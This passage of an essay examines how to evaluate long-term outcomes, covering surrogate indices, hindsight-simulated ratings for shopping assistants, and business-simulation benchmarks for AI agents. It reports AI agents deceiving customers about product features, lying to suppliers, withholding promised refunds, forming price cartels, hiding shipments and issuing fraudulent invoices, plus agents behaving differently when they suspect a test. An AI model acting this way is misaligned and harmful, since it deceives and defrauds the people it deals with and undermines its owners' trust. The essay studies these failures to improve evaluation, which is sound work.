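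| Quarters of data used | Average effect on employment so far | Effect estimated by surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so the average over six quarters was nearly twice the nine-year effect. The index came much closer because its formula reflected how long early jobs tended to last in the other three places.

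Besides random assignment, the method requires surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that the treatment affects the final outcome only through the early measurements, so if two people have the same measurements, knowing which of them received the treatment doesn't help predict their final outcomes. Comparability means that the same early measurements predict the same final outcome in the older data and in the experiment.

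Neither assumption can be checked from the data the method normally uses, because no one in those data has both a known treatment and a known final outcome. Athey and colleagues could check surrogacy only because they had the final outcomes, which they had hidden from the method. The assumption clearly failed when they used three or fewer calendar quarters of data. They suggest building a library of early measurements that have matched long-term results in several past studies.

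### When the better option ranks lower

Suppose a podcast service tests two descriptions of a show. One is accurate, and the other promises a celebrity interview that turns out to last only a minute. In the older data, where all the descriptions were accurate, listeners played a show on three times as many days over two months as in the first week. The index is therefore 3 times the number of days a listener played the show in the first week.

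The misleading description attracts more early listening, because people try several episodes in search of the interview. They then give up on the show.

| Description | First-week days | Episodes finished in first week | Index from days alone | Index from both measurements | Actual days over two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.0 | 0.40 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Misleading | 1.4 | 0.16 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

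If the service used only first-week days, it would choose the misleading description and lose 0.8 days per listener. Surrogacy fails because the description also reduces later listening by disappointing people, an effect that first-week days don't capture. A larger experiment would only make the service more confident in the wrong choice.

The second index adds the number of episodes that listeners finish. If the older data give the formula "days + 5 × episodes finished", this index ranks the descriptions correctly. Athey and colleagues make the same point about clickbait advertisements, where measuring time spent on the seller's website as well as clicks would probably reduce the error. But an extra measurement helps only if it measures the part of the effect that the others miss.

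The formula can also be wrong because people differ. Someone with plenty of free time will listen a lot in both the first week and the eighth, even if the early listening doesn't cause the later listening. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such hidden differences can make the index overestimate long-term effects, even when the whole effect passes through the early measurements.

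### How often early engagement misleads

Reversals like the one in the example seem to be uncommon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants said short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign. They named three exceptions: changes to how a platform judges the quality of content, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing experiments.

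A real experiment at Facebook resembles the case of the misleading description. For a random group of users, Facebook switched off parts of its ranking formula that counted against clickbait and other low-quality content. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts and other items. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube found the opposite pattern when it demoted videos that it classed as "trashy". Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group.

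The participants also said that an elaborate index often does little better than the short-run version of the outcome itself, such as this week's active users when the goal is to predict active users in six months. This seems to conflict with the job-training results, but the participants mostly judged a measure by whether it led to the same decision as the long-term outcome. The six-quarter average would have passed that test because it had the right sign, even though it was far too large. Choosing the best of 200 podcasts is harder because the measure has to put many good options in the right order.

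A high rate of agreement on decisions can also overstate how useful an index is. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that at Netflix the index agreed with the two-month result about 95 per cent of the time. However, most tests found no significant effect, so an index could agree often without being good at finding improvements. The index identified 65 per cent of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the two-month results, and those results supported 79 per cent of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the index.

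Sigerson and colleagues recommend learning the link between early and late outcomes from past experiments rather than from ordinary user records, partly because of the free-time problem. Few platforms have run enough long experiments to do this, so the experts' impression that reversals are rare also comes from a limited number of long tests.

An evaluator may be able to use real outcomes for some users and early measurements for the rest. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) gives the example of a streaming service that enrols users in a test over 12 weeks and wants to know how many stay for 90 days. At a review in the fourth month, the service has the real outcome for about a third of the users and first-week engagement for all of them.

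### Rating advice before the product arrives

A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat doesn't yet know whether the product will be any good. Developers use such ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of collecting these ratings too early.

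They built a simulated marketplace with ten kinds of product, such as televisions and laptops. In each conversation, a customer with a particular requirement chooses among three products or buys nothing. The assistant can see each product's price and eight other features, but the customer has to ask about them. During training, another language model played the customer and gave the ratings.

The researchers scored the customer's actual benefit separately:

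- buying nothing scores 0;
- buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1;
- buying one that does scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

A customer who pays £500 when a suitable product was available for £400 therefore scores 0.8.

When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, customer satisfaction rose while the actual benefit fell below zero. In one conversation, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and the trained assistant said that two of the three televisions had it when none did. An honest answer would have disappointed the customer but led to a score of 0, whereas believing the false answer and buying a television would lead to −1. The customer would discover that the television lacked 8K only after giving the rating.

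In Liang and colleagues' alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what happens after the customer decides, for example that the new television lacks 8K. The rater judges the conversation only after seeing this simulated outcome. With RLHS, satisfaction and actual benefit rose together, and the benefit ended above zero. In the same 8K case, the assistant trained this way said that none of the televisions was suitable.

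An immediate rating depends on the rater's forecast of how the purchase will go, and the assistant can make that forecast more favorable with false claims. A simulation of the outcome can exclude those claims, so they don't improve the simulated result.

#### The human study

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two assistants in ten shopping scenarios, with half using each assistant. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

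| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings differed by only 0.05 points, too little to tell the assistants apart with 100 people in each group. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, they also did not correlate significantly with how much the customer benefited, so collecting more of them would not have revealed the problem.

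The researchers gave participants requirements to shop for, and the only outcome participants saw was whether the product met those requirements. The study is good evidence that people rate an assistant too highly when they can't check its claims, but weaker evidence of how satisfied they would be after living with a product for a year.

#### What the simulator leaves out

Purchases in this marketplace are easy to simulate, since the main consequence is whether the product has a listed feature. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the assistant no incentive to deceive, because the simulator's errors don't depend on what the assistant says. But the assistant still influences which product the customer buys. Suppose one television costs £300 and usually fails after 13 months, while another costs £400 and lasts ten years. A simulator that ignores breakdowns would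 treat both as suitable, and training would favour recommending the cheaper one, which the assistant could do without saying anything false.

Rating after a simulated outcome also loses the protection MONA gets when an overseer judges each step without seeing its result. If the assistant found a kind of purchase that the simulator overrated, training would reinforce it.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough where consequences unfold over many stages. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) describes a similar problem for companies that test products on simulated users. The simulated reactions have to predict real people's initial reactions, which in turn have to predict the long-term outcome. Even if a simulator predicted perfectly that customers would be pleased with the £300 television in the first week, the company would still not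 know about the breakdowns.

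## A simulated vending business: one bank balance after a year

An evaluator can simulate the whole period and observe a late outcome instead of forecasting it. Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents behave when they work for long periods without supervision, released *Vending-Bench 2* in November 2025. The test simulates a year of trading in which a language model runs a vending machine in San Francisco. The model's score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

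The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a vending machine. It finds wholesalers online, orders by email, sets prices and moves deliveries from storage to the machine. Sales depend on prices, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to replace an offer with a worse one. Honest suppliers may deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. If the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early.

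Andon Labs tells the agent that only its closing bank balance counts, not profits it could still make later.

### From net worth to cash

The first version of the test, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), scored an agent by its net worth, which was its cash, the coins still in the machine and its unsold stock at wholesale prices. An agent with $1,000 in the bank and $3,000 worth of unsold drinks would have scored $4,000 in that version but scores $1,000 in the second.

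Net worth counts unsold stock at the price the agent paid for it, so an agent can buy drinks it will never sell without lowering its score. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the top model at the time, kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from storage. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one finished with more than $500 in cash, and it was not the run with the highest net worth. Scoring by bank balance would therefore have put a different run first.

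The first version also stopped each run after 2,000 messages instead of on a fixed date, so agents that used fewer messages per day ran for more simulated days. The second version runs every agent for one simulated year.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of $15,515. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Claude Fable 5.2 was twelfth with $9,628.

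Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times the leader's balance. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, treats this estimate as a measure of skilled human performance, but Andon Labs calculated the figure rather than observing it in a game. The calculation assumes that the player sells the most profitable item the models had found, gets suppliers down to half price, and uses the first 60 days of sales to work out what to stock.

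The balance also leaves out the cost of running the agent. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a simulated year cost $810 to run with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which finished with an average balance of $14,428. Subtracting these costs shrinks Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

### How the agents made their money

A bank balance doesn't show how an agent treated the people it dealt with. Claude Opus 4.6 led the test with $8,017. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that in that run, a customer asked for a refund on an expired Snickers bar, and the agent agreed to pay but then didn't, reasoning that "every dollar matters".

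Agents also misbehaved in Vending-Bench Arena, where several of them run machines at the same location and can email one another. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a game between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others not to sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to penalise or disqualify Opus.

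Opus 5 went on to break more agreements than its rivals. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports 11 for Opus 5, two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 dropped one deal with Kimi K3 and didn't say so for a week, while both competitors undercut Kimi K3's prices. Opus 5 also became a wholesaler and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

In September, Andon Labs tested three newer models. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the true number was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. The table compares these models with two earlier ones.

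| Model | Average balance, solo year | Conduct reported by Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Never joined a cartel, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

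Some of the lies made money. Opus 5.5 was buying sodas at $1.35 each when it told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The second supplier matched that price. At ten sodas a day, saving 35 cents on each would add about $1,280 to the year's balance.

### Did better conduct cost money?

Opus 5.5 earned $1,947 less than Opus 5, but its refusal to collude can't explain the difference, because the balances in the table come from solo runs, where there are no rivals. Opus 5 colluded in every arena game, while Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times.

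An earlier pair of models gives a similar result. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its recent predecessors and showed none of their other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. It also earned much less than Opus 4.7, and most of the reasons look like poor business sense. Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and it often left the machine mostly empty.

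Honesty may have weakened Opus 4.8's negotiating, since Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. But part of the gap closed when Andon Labs had Opus 4.8 reason less before acting. Its results improved a lot, though they stayed below those of Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning had filled the model's limited memory, so it had to compress its records more often and forgot more.

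Bad conduct didn't guarantee a high score either. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing in five arena games. It also falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, to get a better deal. It still finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the arena and behind Opus 4.7 in the solo test. GPT-6 Astra never lied and finished near the top, so the results give little support to the idea that an agent must deceive people to do well. But they do show that the score gives an agent no reason to avoid deception when deception would make it more money.

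### The agents did what they were asked

A natural defence of these agents is that they followed their instructions. Andon Labs told them to maximise a bank balance and said nothing else would count. The customers and suppliers are simulated, so nobody loses any money. People don't call a poker player dishonest for bluffing, and an agent that thinks the test is a game may see its emails the same way.

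This is a good defence of the score as a measure of making money under the simulation's rules. It also makes "reward hacking" a doubtful label for the lies, since Andon Labs asked for money and the agents earned it. But a real owner would care about more than the closing balance. Price-fixing between competitors is a crime in the United States, and the fine might arrive long after the year had ended. If a cartel added $2,000 to the balance and carried a 5 per cent chance of a $100,000 fine, the owner's expected net loss would be $3,000.

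An evaluator could deduct a penalty for each lie, but an agent that maximises the total would then lie whenever a lie earned more than the penalty. Andon Labs instead reports conduct alongside the balance, which avoids having to choose a penalty but leaves readers to decide how much conduct matters. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending test, notes that final results also reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Some newer business tests therefore trace gains and losses to particular actions.

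The argument is weaker as a defence of the models, because the instructions can't account for the differences in their behaviour. Every model received the same goal, yet GPT-6 Astra never lied, while Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

It is harder to say what the difference would mean in a real shop, because many models suspect that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". But its belief that nobody would be hurt did not remove all of its limits. It had earlier called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to.

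TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the simulation doesn't prove Opus 5 would act the same way in a live business. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs responds that nobody has established that models can tell a test from real work as reliably as people can tell a video game from life. An agent that mistakes a real customer for a simulated one could cause harm.

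Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5 were more favourable. Its *System Card* (2026) reports "no new concerning alignment properties", and TechFeed adds that Anthropic found a lower rate of deception than in its other recent models. Both results can be true, because a model may rarely deceive people in standard audits and still do so when a rival is undercutting it and only profit counts.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also score lower. Fable 5.2 remembered details of the original Vending-Bench paper, including how the simulation sets demand for each product, and it mistook supplier failures and customer complaints for traps. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices and paid about 40 per cent more than necessary for the same goods. 新智元 reports that Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the poor result. Weak bargaining and a poor memory also hurt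 the model. But its balance of $9,628 may understate what it would earn if it believed the business was real.

### Five runs and one average

Each balance on the leaderboard is an average over a few runs, usually five or six. Two agents can have the same average even if one always makes a modest profit and the other sometimes makes a large profit and sometimes fails.

Andon Labs gives a range with each average. In September it listed GPT-6 Astra at $15,515 ± $1,074, Claude Opus 5 at $11,182 ± $2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7 at $10,937 ± $1,181. The $245 gap between the two Claude models is far too small to show which is better. The strength of the evidence for Astra's $4,333 lead over Opus 5 depends on what the ranges measure. If they are standard deviations over five runs, the lead is about four times its standard error, which is strong evidence. If they are standard errors of the averages, the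 lead is only 1.8 times its standard error, and chance becomes a more plausible explanation.

Results from the first version show how much an average can hide:

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human, one run only | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 |

Sonnet made money in three of its five runs. The other two finished with between $476 and $500, so the successful three must have averaged about $3,375, and the five-run average of $2,218 is not typical of either group. Judged by its worst run, Sonnet did no better than Gemini 1.5 Flash and clearly worse than the human player, although Backlund and Petersson note that one person playing once had fewer chances to do badly.

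Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent treated an undelivered order as delivered, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It also misread the bankruptcy rule as ending the run after ten days without sales. It wrote to an executive team that didn't exist, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the $2 fee kept leaving its account. Collapses like this had no clear connection to when the agent's memory filled up.

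The current leaderboard lets readers switch from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean. For five runs, the geometric mean is the fifth root of the five balances multiplied together, so a single very low balance pulls it down sharply. In an invented example, a steady agent ends every run with $9,000, while an erratic one ends four runs with $12,000 and the fifth with $100:

| Agent | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
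|---|---|---|
| Steady | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Erratic | $9,620 | about $4,600 |

The geometric mean also has a fault, which is that it gives small differences between near-zero balances more weight than most owners would. If the erratic agent's bad run ended with $1 instead of $100, its geometric mean would drop to about $1,830, and if that run ended with exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero.

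### A bet that grows on average and shrinks in practice

The gap between the two means becomes much larger when an agent reinvests everything it has. Consider a bet on a coin toss that raises a player's money by 50 per cent or cuts it by 40 per cent. The average result of one round is

0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05

so the expected amount grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins one round and loses another has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original money, whichever comes first. Over many rounds, wins and losses come out roughly equal, and the typical growth factor per round is

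√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5 per cent. For players who start with $500 and stake everything each time, the results are

| Rounds | Average amount | Median amount | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $814 | $295 | 38% |
| 20 | $1,327 | $174 | 25% |
| 100 | $65,751 | $2.58 | 14% |

After 100 rounds, more than half of the high average comes from players who won at least 71 times, and only about one player in 62,000 does that. An evaluator who tested this strategy with five runs would almost certainly see an average far below the true one.

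The physicist Ole Peters uses this bet to argue that expected return is the wrong thing to maximise when gains compound, because a person plays only one sequence of rounds and doesn't receive the average over all possible sequences. On this view, the player should maximise the rate at which money grows over time, which here means staking a quarter of the money each round. A win then multiplies the total by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9, so the typical player gains about 0.6 per cent a round and has about $931 after 100 rounds.

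Ruin makes the problem worse, because no later gain can make up for it. An agent might spend all its cash once a month on an order from an unknown supplier. Six times in ten the order doubles its money, and otherwise the supplier is a fraud and the agent loses everything. The expected balance grows by 20 per cent a month, from $500 to about $4,460 after a year. But only one agent in 459 gets through all twelve months, with about $2 million, and the rest have nothing. This strategy still has a higher expected balance than one that reliably ends the year with $4,000.

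### Changing what the average is taken over

Economists have a standard reply, which is that the fault lies in averaging dollars and not in averaging as such. The evaluator should first convert each amount of money into utility, a number for how much that amount is worth to the person who gets it, and then take the average of the utilities. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithm for this in 1738. With logarithmic utility, the average change from one round of the coin bet is

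0.5 × ln 1.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.6 ≈ −0.053

so the player should refuse to stake everything. The logarithm also falls without limit as the balance approaches zero, which rules out any strategy with a chance of total ruin. Ranking agents by average log balance gives the same order as ranking them by geometric mean. An engineer could even train an agent this way by making each day's reward the logarithm of today's balance divided by yesterday's. Over a year, the undiscounted sum of these rewards is the logarithm of the closing balance divided by the opening one.

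The reply works mathematically, but someone still has to choose the utility function. If utility is the square root of wealth, refusing the coin bet is narrowly better. If it is wealth to the power 0.6, the player should accept every round, although the median player will have $2.58 left after 100 rounds. Peters would derive the right function from the way the money grows. His critics answer that the growth rate can't settle how much risk to accept, because that is up to the person taking it. The critics seem right that two people can reasonably want different things from the same bet. But anyone who ranks agents by average dollars has also chosen a utility function, one that values the millionth dollar as much as the first.

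The choice matters less for a vending machine than for the coin bet. A larger bank balance lets the agent place bigger orders in the early weeks, but one machine can sell only so many drinks a day, so its profits soon stop compounding. The $63,000 estimate is a fixed daily profit multiplied by a number of days. The agent can still go broke. Futurism reports that in an earlier experiment with a real vending kiosk in a newspaper's offices, an agent started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

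A company with a thousand machines could reasonably choose its agent by the arithmetic mean, because profits from good runs would cover the losses from bad ones. This works only if the agents fail independently. If all thousand use the same model and buy from the same fraudulent supplier in the same week, the company is in much the same position as an owner with a single machine.

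## Companies and a football club: where the run is stopped

Andon Labs scores its vending agents only on their balance at the end of a simulated year, so the agents have no reason to plan beyond it. Any test of a business has to stop at some point, and money spent shortly before then counts as a loss even if it would have paid off later.

Three tests from 2026 stop after very different lengths of time. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, had AI models run real businesses for just over three days. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a software company for 500 days. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a football club for 20 years.

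| Test | Length | What counts | Spending that hasn't paid off by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMM-Bench | 77 real hours | Average profit per business | Counts as a loss |
| CEO-Bench | 500 simulated days | Closing cash | Counts as a loss |
| FM-Bench | 20 simulated years | Honours, net worth and squad value | Counts in part |

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In MMM-Bench, three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The agents thought up products, built websites, bought advertising and sold to real customers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, lists the rules: no cold outreach, easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and no products a customer could get by asking a chatbot.

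| Model | Sales | Average result per business | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | −$89 | −$18 | −$254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | −$203 | −$95 | −$503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | −$256 | −$130 | −$311 |

Every business lost money, so an agent that spent nothing would have come first. Astra came closest to that, spending only $65 per business on advertising. It also turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally. According to Faisal, Andon Labs said Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) adds that the lab thought Astra reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data.

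Claude's funeral-programme business took in $338, more than any of the other 14 businesses, but also lost the most. Its costs must have been about $841. All five Claude businesses together took in $698 and spent about $1,711. Faisal reports that 1.7 per cent of clicks on Claude's advertisements led to a purchase, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. At 4 per cent, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,642. If the extra orders had cost nothing to deliver, Claude would have lost about $14 per business and finished first.

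The order of the top two is uncertain in any case, because with five businesses each, the $113 gap between Astra and Claude is only about 1.3 times its standard error. Without the funeral business, Claude's average loss would have been $128.

### What three days of sales can't show

An invented example shows how much the stopping time can matter. Three agents sell permit reports to builders. The first does nothing. The second spends $60 on advertising and makes no sales in the first three days, then earns $2 a day from the customers it has attracted. The third spends $600, takes in $30 in the first three days, then earns $12 a day.

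| Agent | Day 3 | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advertising | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $60 of advertising | −$60 | −$6 | $54 | $114 |
| $600 of advertising | −$570 | −$246 | $114 | $474 |

The biggest advertiser is last on day 3 and still last on day 30. It recovers its outlay on day 51 and takes the lead on day 55.

Suppose instead that its customers never come back. On day 90 it is still at −$570 and in last place. Its accounts on day 3 are the same in both cases, so a three-day test can't show whether the investment was good or wasted.

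The real businesses are in the same position. A builder may need an energy report for each new house, so one sale could lead to several more. A family seldom needs a second funeral programme soon after the first, and demand for a Santa service falls after Christmas. More time would also have let the agents improve their advertisements, or lose more money on bad ones. Repeat visits might serve as a surrogate for later profit if records from older businesses were available.

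Costs can arrive late too. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar test in which seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. One, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, and no model earned any revenue. But if a few strangers had paid, Qwen 3.8's balance would have been higher when the run ended, and many of the complaints and refunds would probably have come later.

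Almost all of the seven agents spent most of their time asleep, and one slept for over 40 hours in a row. The agents still used about $2,800 worth of computing, nearly eight times the $360 they spent on real purchases. MMM-Bench leaves computing costs out of its profit figures.

### A software company with a last day

In CEO-Bench, the agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is its cash on day 500. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

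Research takes a long time to pay off:

1. The agent pays for a research project.
2. After a random delay, the project raises the quality of the product by a random amount.
3. Some people who had found the product too poor for its price now subscribe, and some existing customers stay longer.
4. Subscribers pay on their billing days.

Competitors then raise customers' expectations, which erodes the advantage. They match general improvements faster than ones aimed at a particular group of customers.

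Reputation builds up more gradually. Each day, the simulator compares the quality a customer experiences with the quality the customer expects at that price, and blends the difference into a running average:

satisfaction today = λ × satisfaction yesterday + (1 − λ) × (experienced quality − expected quality)

If λ were 0.9, a lasting improvement of 1 point would raise satisfaction by 0.1 on the first day and by about 0.65 after ten days. Satisfied customers improve the company's reputation a little each day, and a better reputation means that the same advertising attracts more people. Harm is also delayed, so an agent that cuts customer support saves money at once, while the cancellations and the damage to the company's reputation come later.

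These delays make some good investments unattractive near the end. Suppose a research project costs $100,000, takes 40 days, and then adds $1,000 a day to profit. It needs 140 days to break even, so the latest day on which it pays to start is

500 − 40 − 100 = day 360

If the agent starts the project on day 400, it earns $60,000 before the run stops and lowers the score by $40,000. An owner who kept the company would break even on day 540 and profit from then on.

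The best runs show some of this planning for the end. GPT-5.6 Sol built a large customer base early, then wound it down to zero by day 420, and finished with $11.3 million. Claude Fable 5 kept its customers into the final week and finished with $12.6 million. But in a forecast it programmed on day 469, it assumed that weekly spending on operations, including customer support, would fall from $35,000 to $7,000 by the last week.

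Closing cash leaves out the value of a company's customers, though a buyer would normally pay more for a company that has some. That value may have been small here. In its main scenario, Fable 5 forecast a gain of only about $16,000 over the last five weeks, so its remaining customers were bringing in little more than they cost.

### Results from three runs each

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models, three times each. These are some of the results:

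| Agent | Closing cash, best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | Not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $0.04 million | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 |

Of the 16 models, 13 finished below their starting balance even in their best runs, and four of those 13 went bankrupt every time.

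Ranking by the best run favours agents that take large risks. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs ended in bankruptcy around day 190, so its median result is bankruptcy. Qwen 3.7 Max survived all three runs, although it lost at least 63 per cent of its money each time. If bankruptcy counts as zero, Sol still has a much higher average, about $3.8 million. All the runs used the same random seed, which fixes much of the randomness in the simulated world, so the agents' choices probably explain most of the differences.

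The stopping day matters here as well. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million partway through a run, but its best completed run ended with about $33,000. A shorter test could have made it look like one of the strongest models.

The rule-based program doesn't use a language model. It fixes its prices and usage limits, concentrates on a few customer groups, and adjusts its computing capacity to recent demand. It beat every model, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Chen and colleagues searched through many versions of the program and reported the best, while each model had three attempts and no such search. Still, its result shows that simple, steady management could earn a large profit. Chen and colleagues loosely estimate the highest possible closing cash at $2.2 billion.

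They also shortened the run to 50 days and told the agents to maximise cash over that period. No model they tested made a profit, and they conclude that models are weak even at short-term goals. Another possible explanation is that 50 days is too short for a company with no customers to recover its costs, in which case the best strategy would be to spend almost nothing, as Astra did.

### The football score, term by term

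FM-Bench tries to reduce these problems through its scoring formula. The agent manages one of 16 clubs for 20 seasons. It buys and sells players, agrees contracts, invests in facilities and a youth academy, and picks the team. Its score is

score = 18 × ln(1 + H/60) ± 10 × ln(1 + |V|/40) + 6 × ln(1 + M/80)

H is the number of honours points, V is the club's gain in net worth, and M is the value of its squad, both in millions of credits. The middle term has the same sign as V.

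For a club with 500 honours points, a gain of 400 million and a squad worth 240 million, the three terms are 40.2, 24.0 and 8.3, which add up to a score of 72.5.

#### Honours

A league title adds 100 points to H and a top-four finish adds 20. The points from all the seasons go into one undiscounted sum, so a title in the first season is worth as much as one in the last. This discourages clubs from neglecting the early years to prepare for a strong finish. A club can win only one league title per season, so it can't make up for a wasted season later.

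#### Logarithms

The logarithms keep success in one area from hiding failure in the others. A club's first title adds 17.7 points to the score, its second adds 8.7 and its tenth only 1.8. A club that dominates the league therefore gains more from looking after its finances than it would under a plain sum. The drawback is that a club with nine titles and one with ten get almost the same score for them.

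#### Net worth

V compares the club's average net worth over the last three seasons with its net worth on the first day. Averaging makes last-minute tricks less effective. A deal that raises net worth by 90 million in only the final season adds 30 million to the average, before the adjustment for inflation.

That adjustment reduces later values by about 4 per cent a year, so 100 million credits in year 20 count as about 46 million. Without it, a club could seem to grow just because prices had risen. The arithmetic is the same as discounting with a γ of about 0.962 per year, but the purpose is different. The adjustment doesn't apply to honours.

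Net worth also includes part of the value of investments that haven't paid off yet. Players count at 80 per cent of their market value, and facilities under construction at 50 per cent. If a club buys a player worth 10 million for 10 million, its net worth falls by 2 million. Buying a player raises this part of the club's score only if the price is below 80 per cent of market value.

The one exception is cash above three times the annual wage bill, which counts at only 30 per cent to discourage hoarding. A club with more cash than that can raise its measured net worth by spending some of it, even at ordinary prices.

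#### Squad value

M is the average value of the squad over the last three seasons, with the same inflation adjustment. It discourages a manager from selling the best players and keeping the money. Wang and colleagues gave it the lowest weight because buying players, even in a poor purchase, raises M directly.

#### Ending early

A club that drops out after t of the 20 seasons has its score multiplied by

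0.8 × (t/20)^1.5

This reduction discourages quitting while ahead. If the club in the example dropped out after ten seasons with the same honours and assets, its score would fall from 72.5 to 20.5. The reduction doesn't apply to negative scores, because bringing them closer to zero would reward a failing manager for getting fired.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of honours and assets, ending the run earlier never improves the score. The proof doesn't cover a club whose finances would have kept getting worse, because getting fired could still spare it some later losses. They test for that separately.

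### How the ranking changes over 20 seasons

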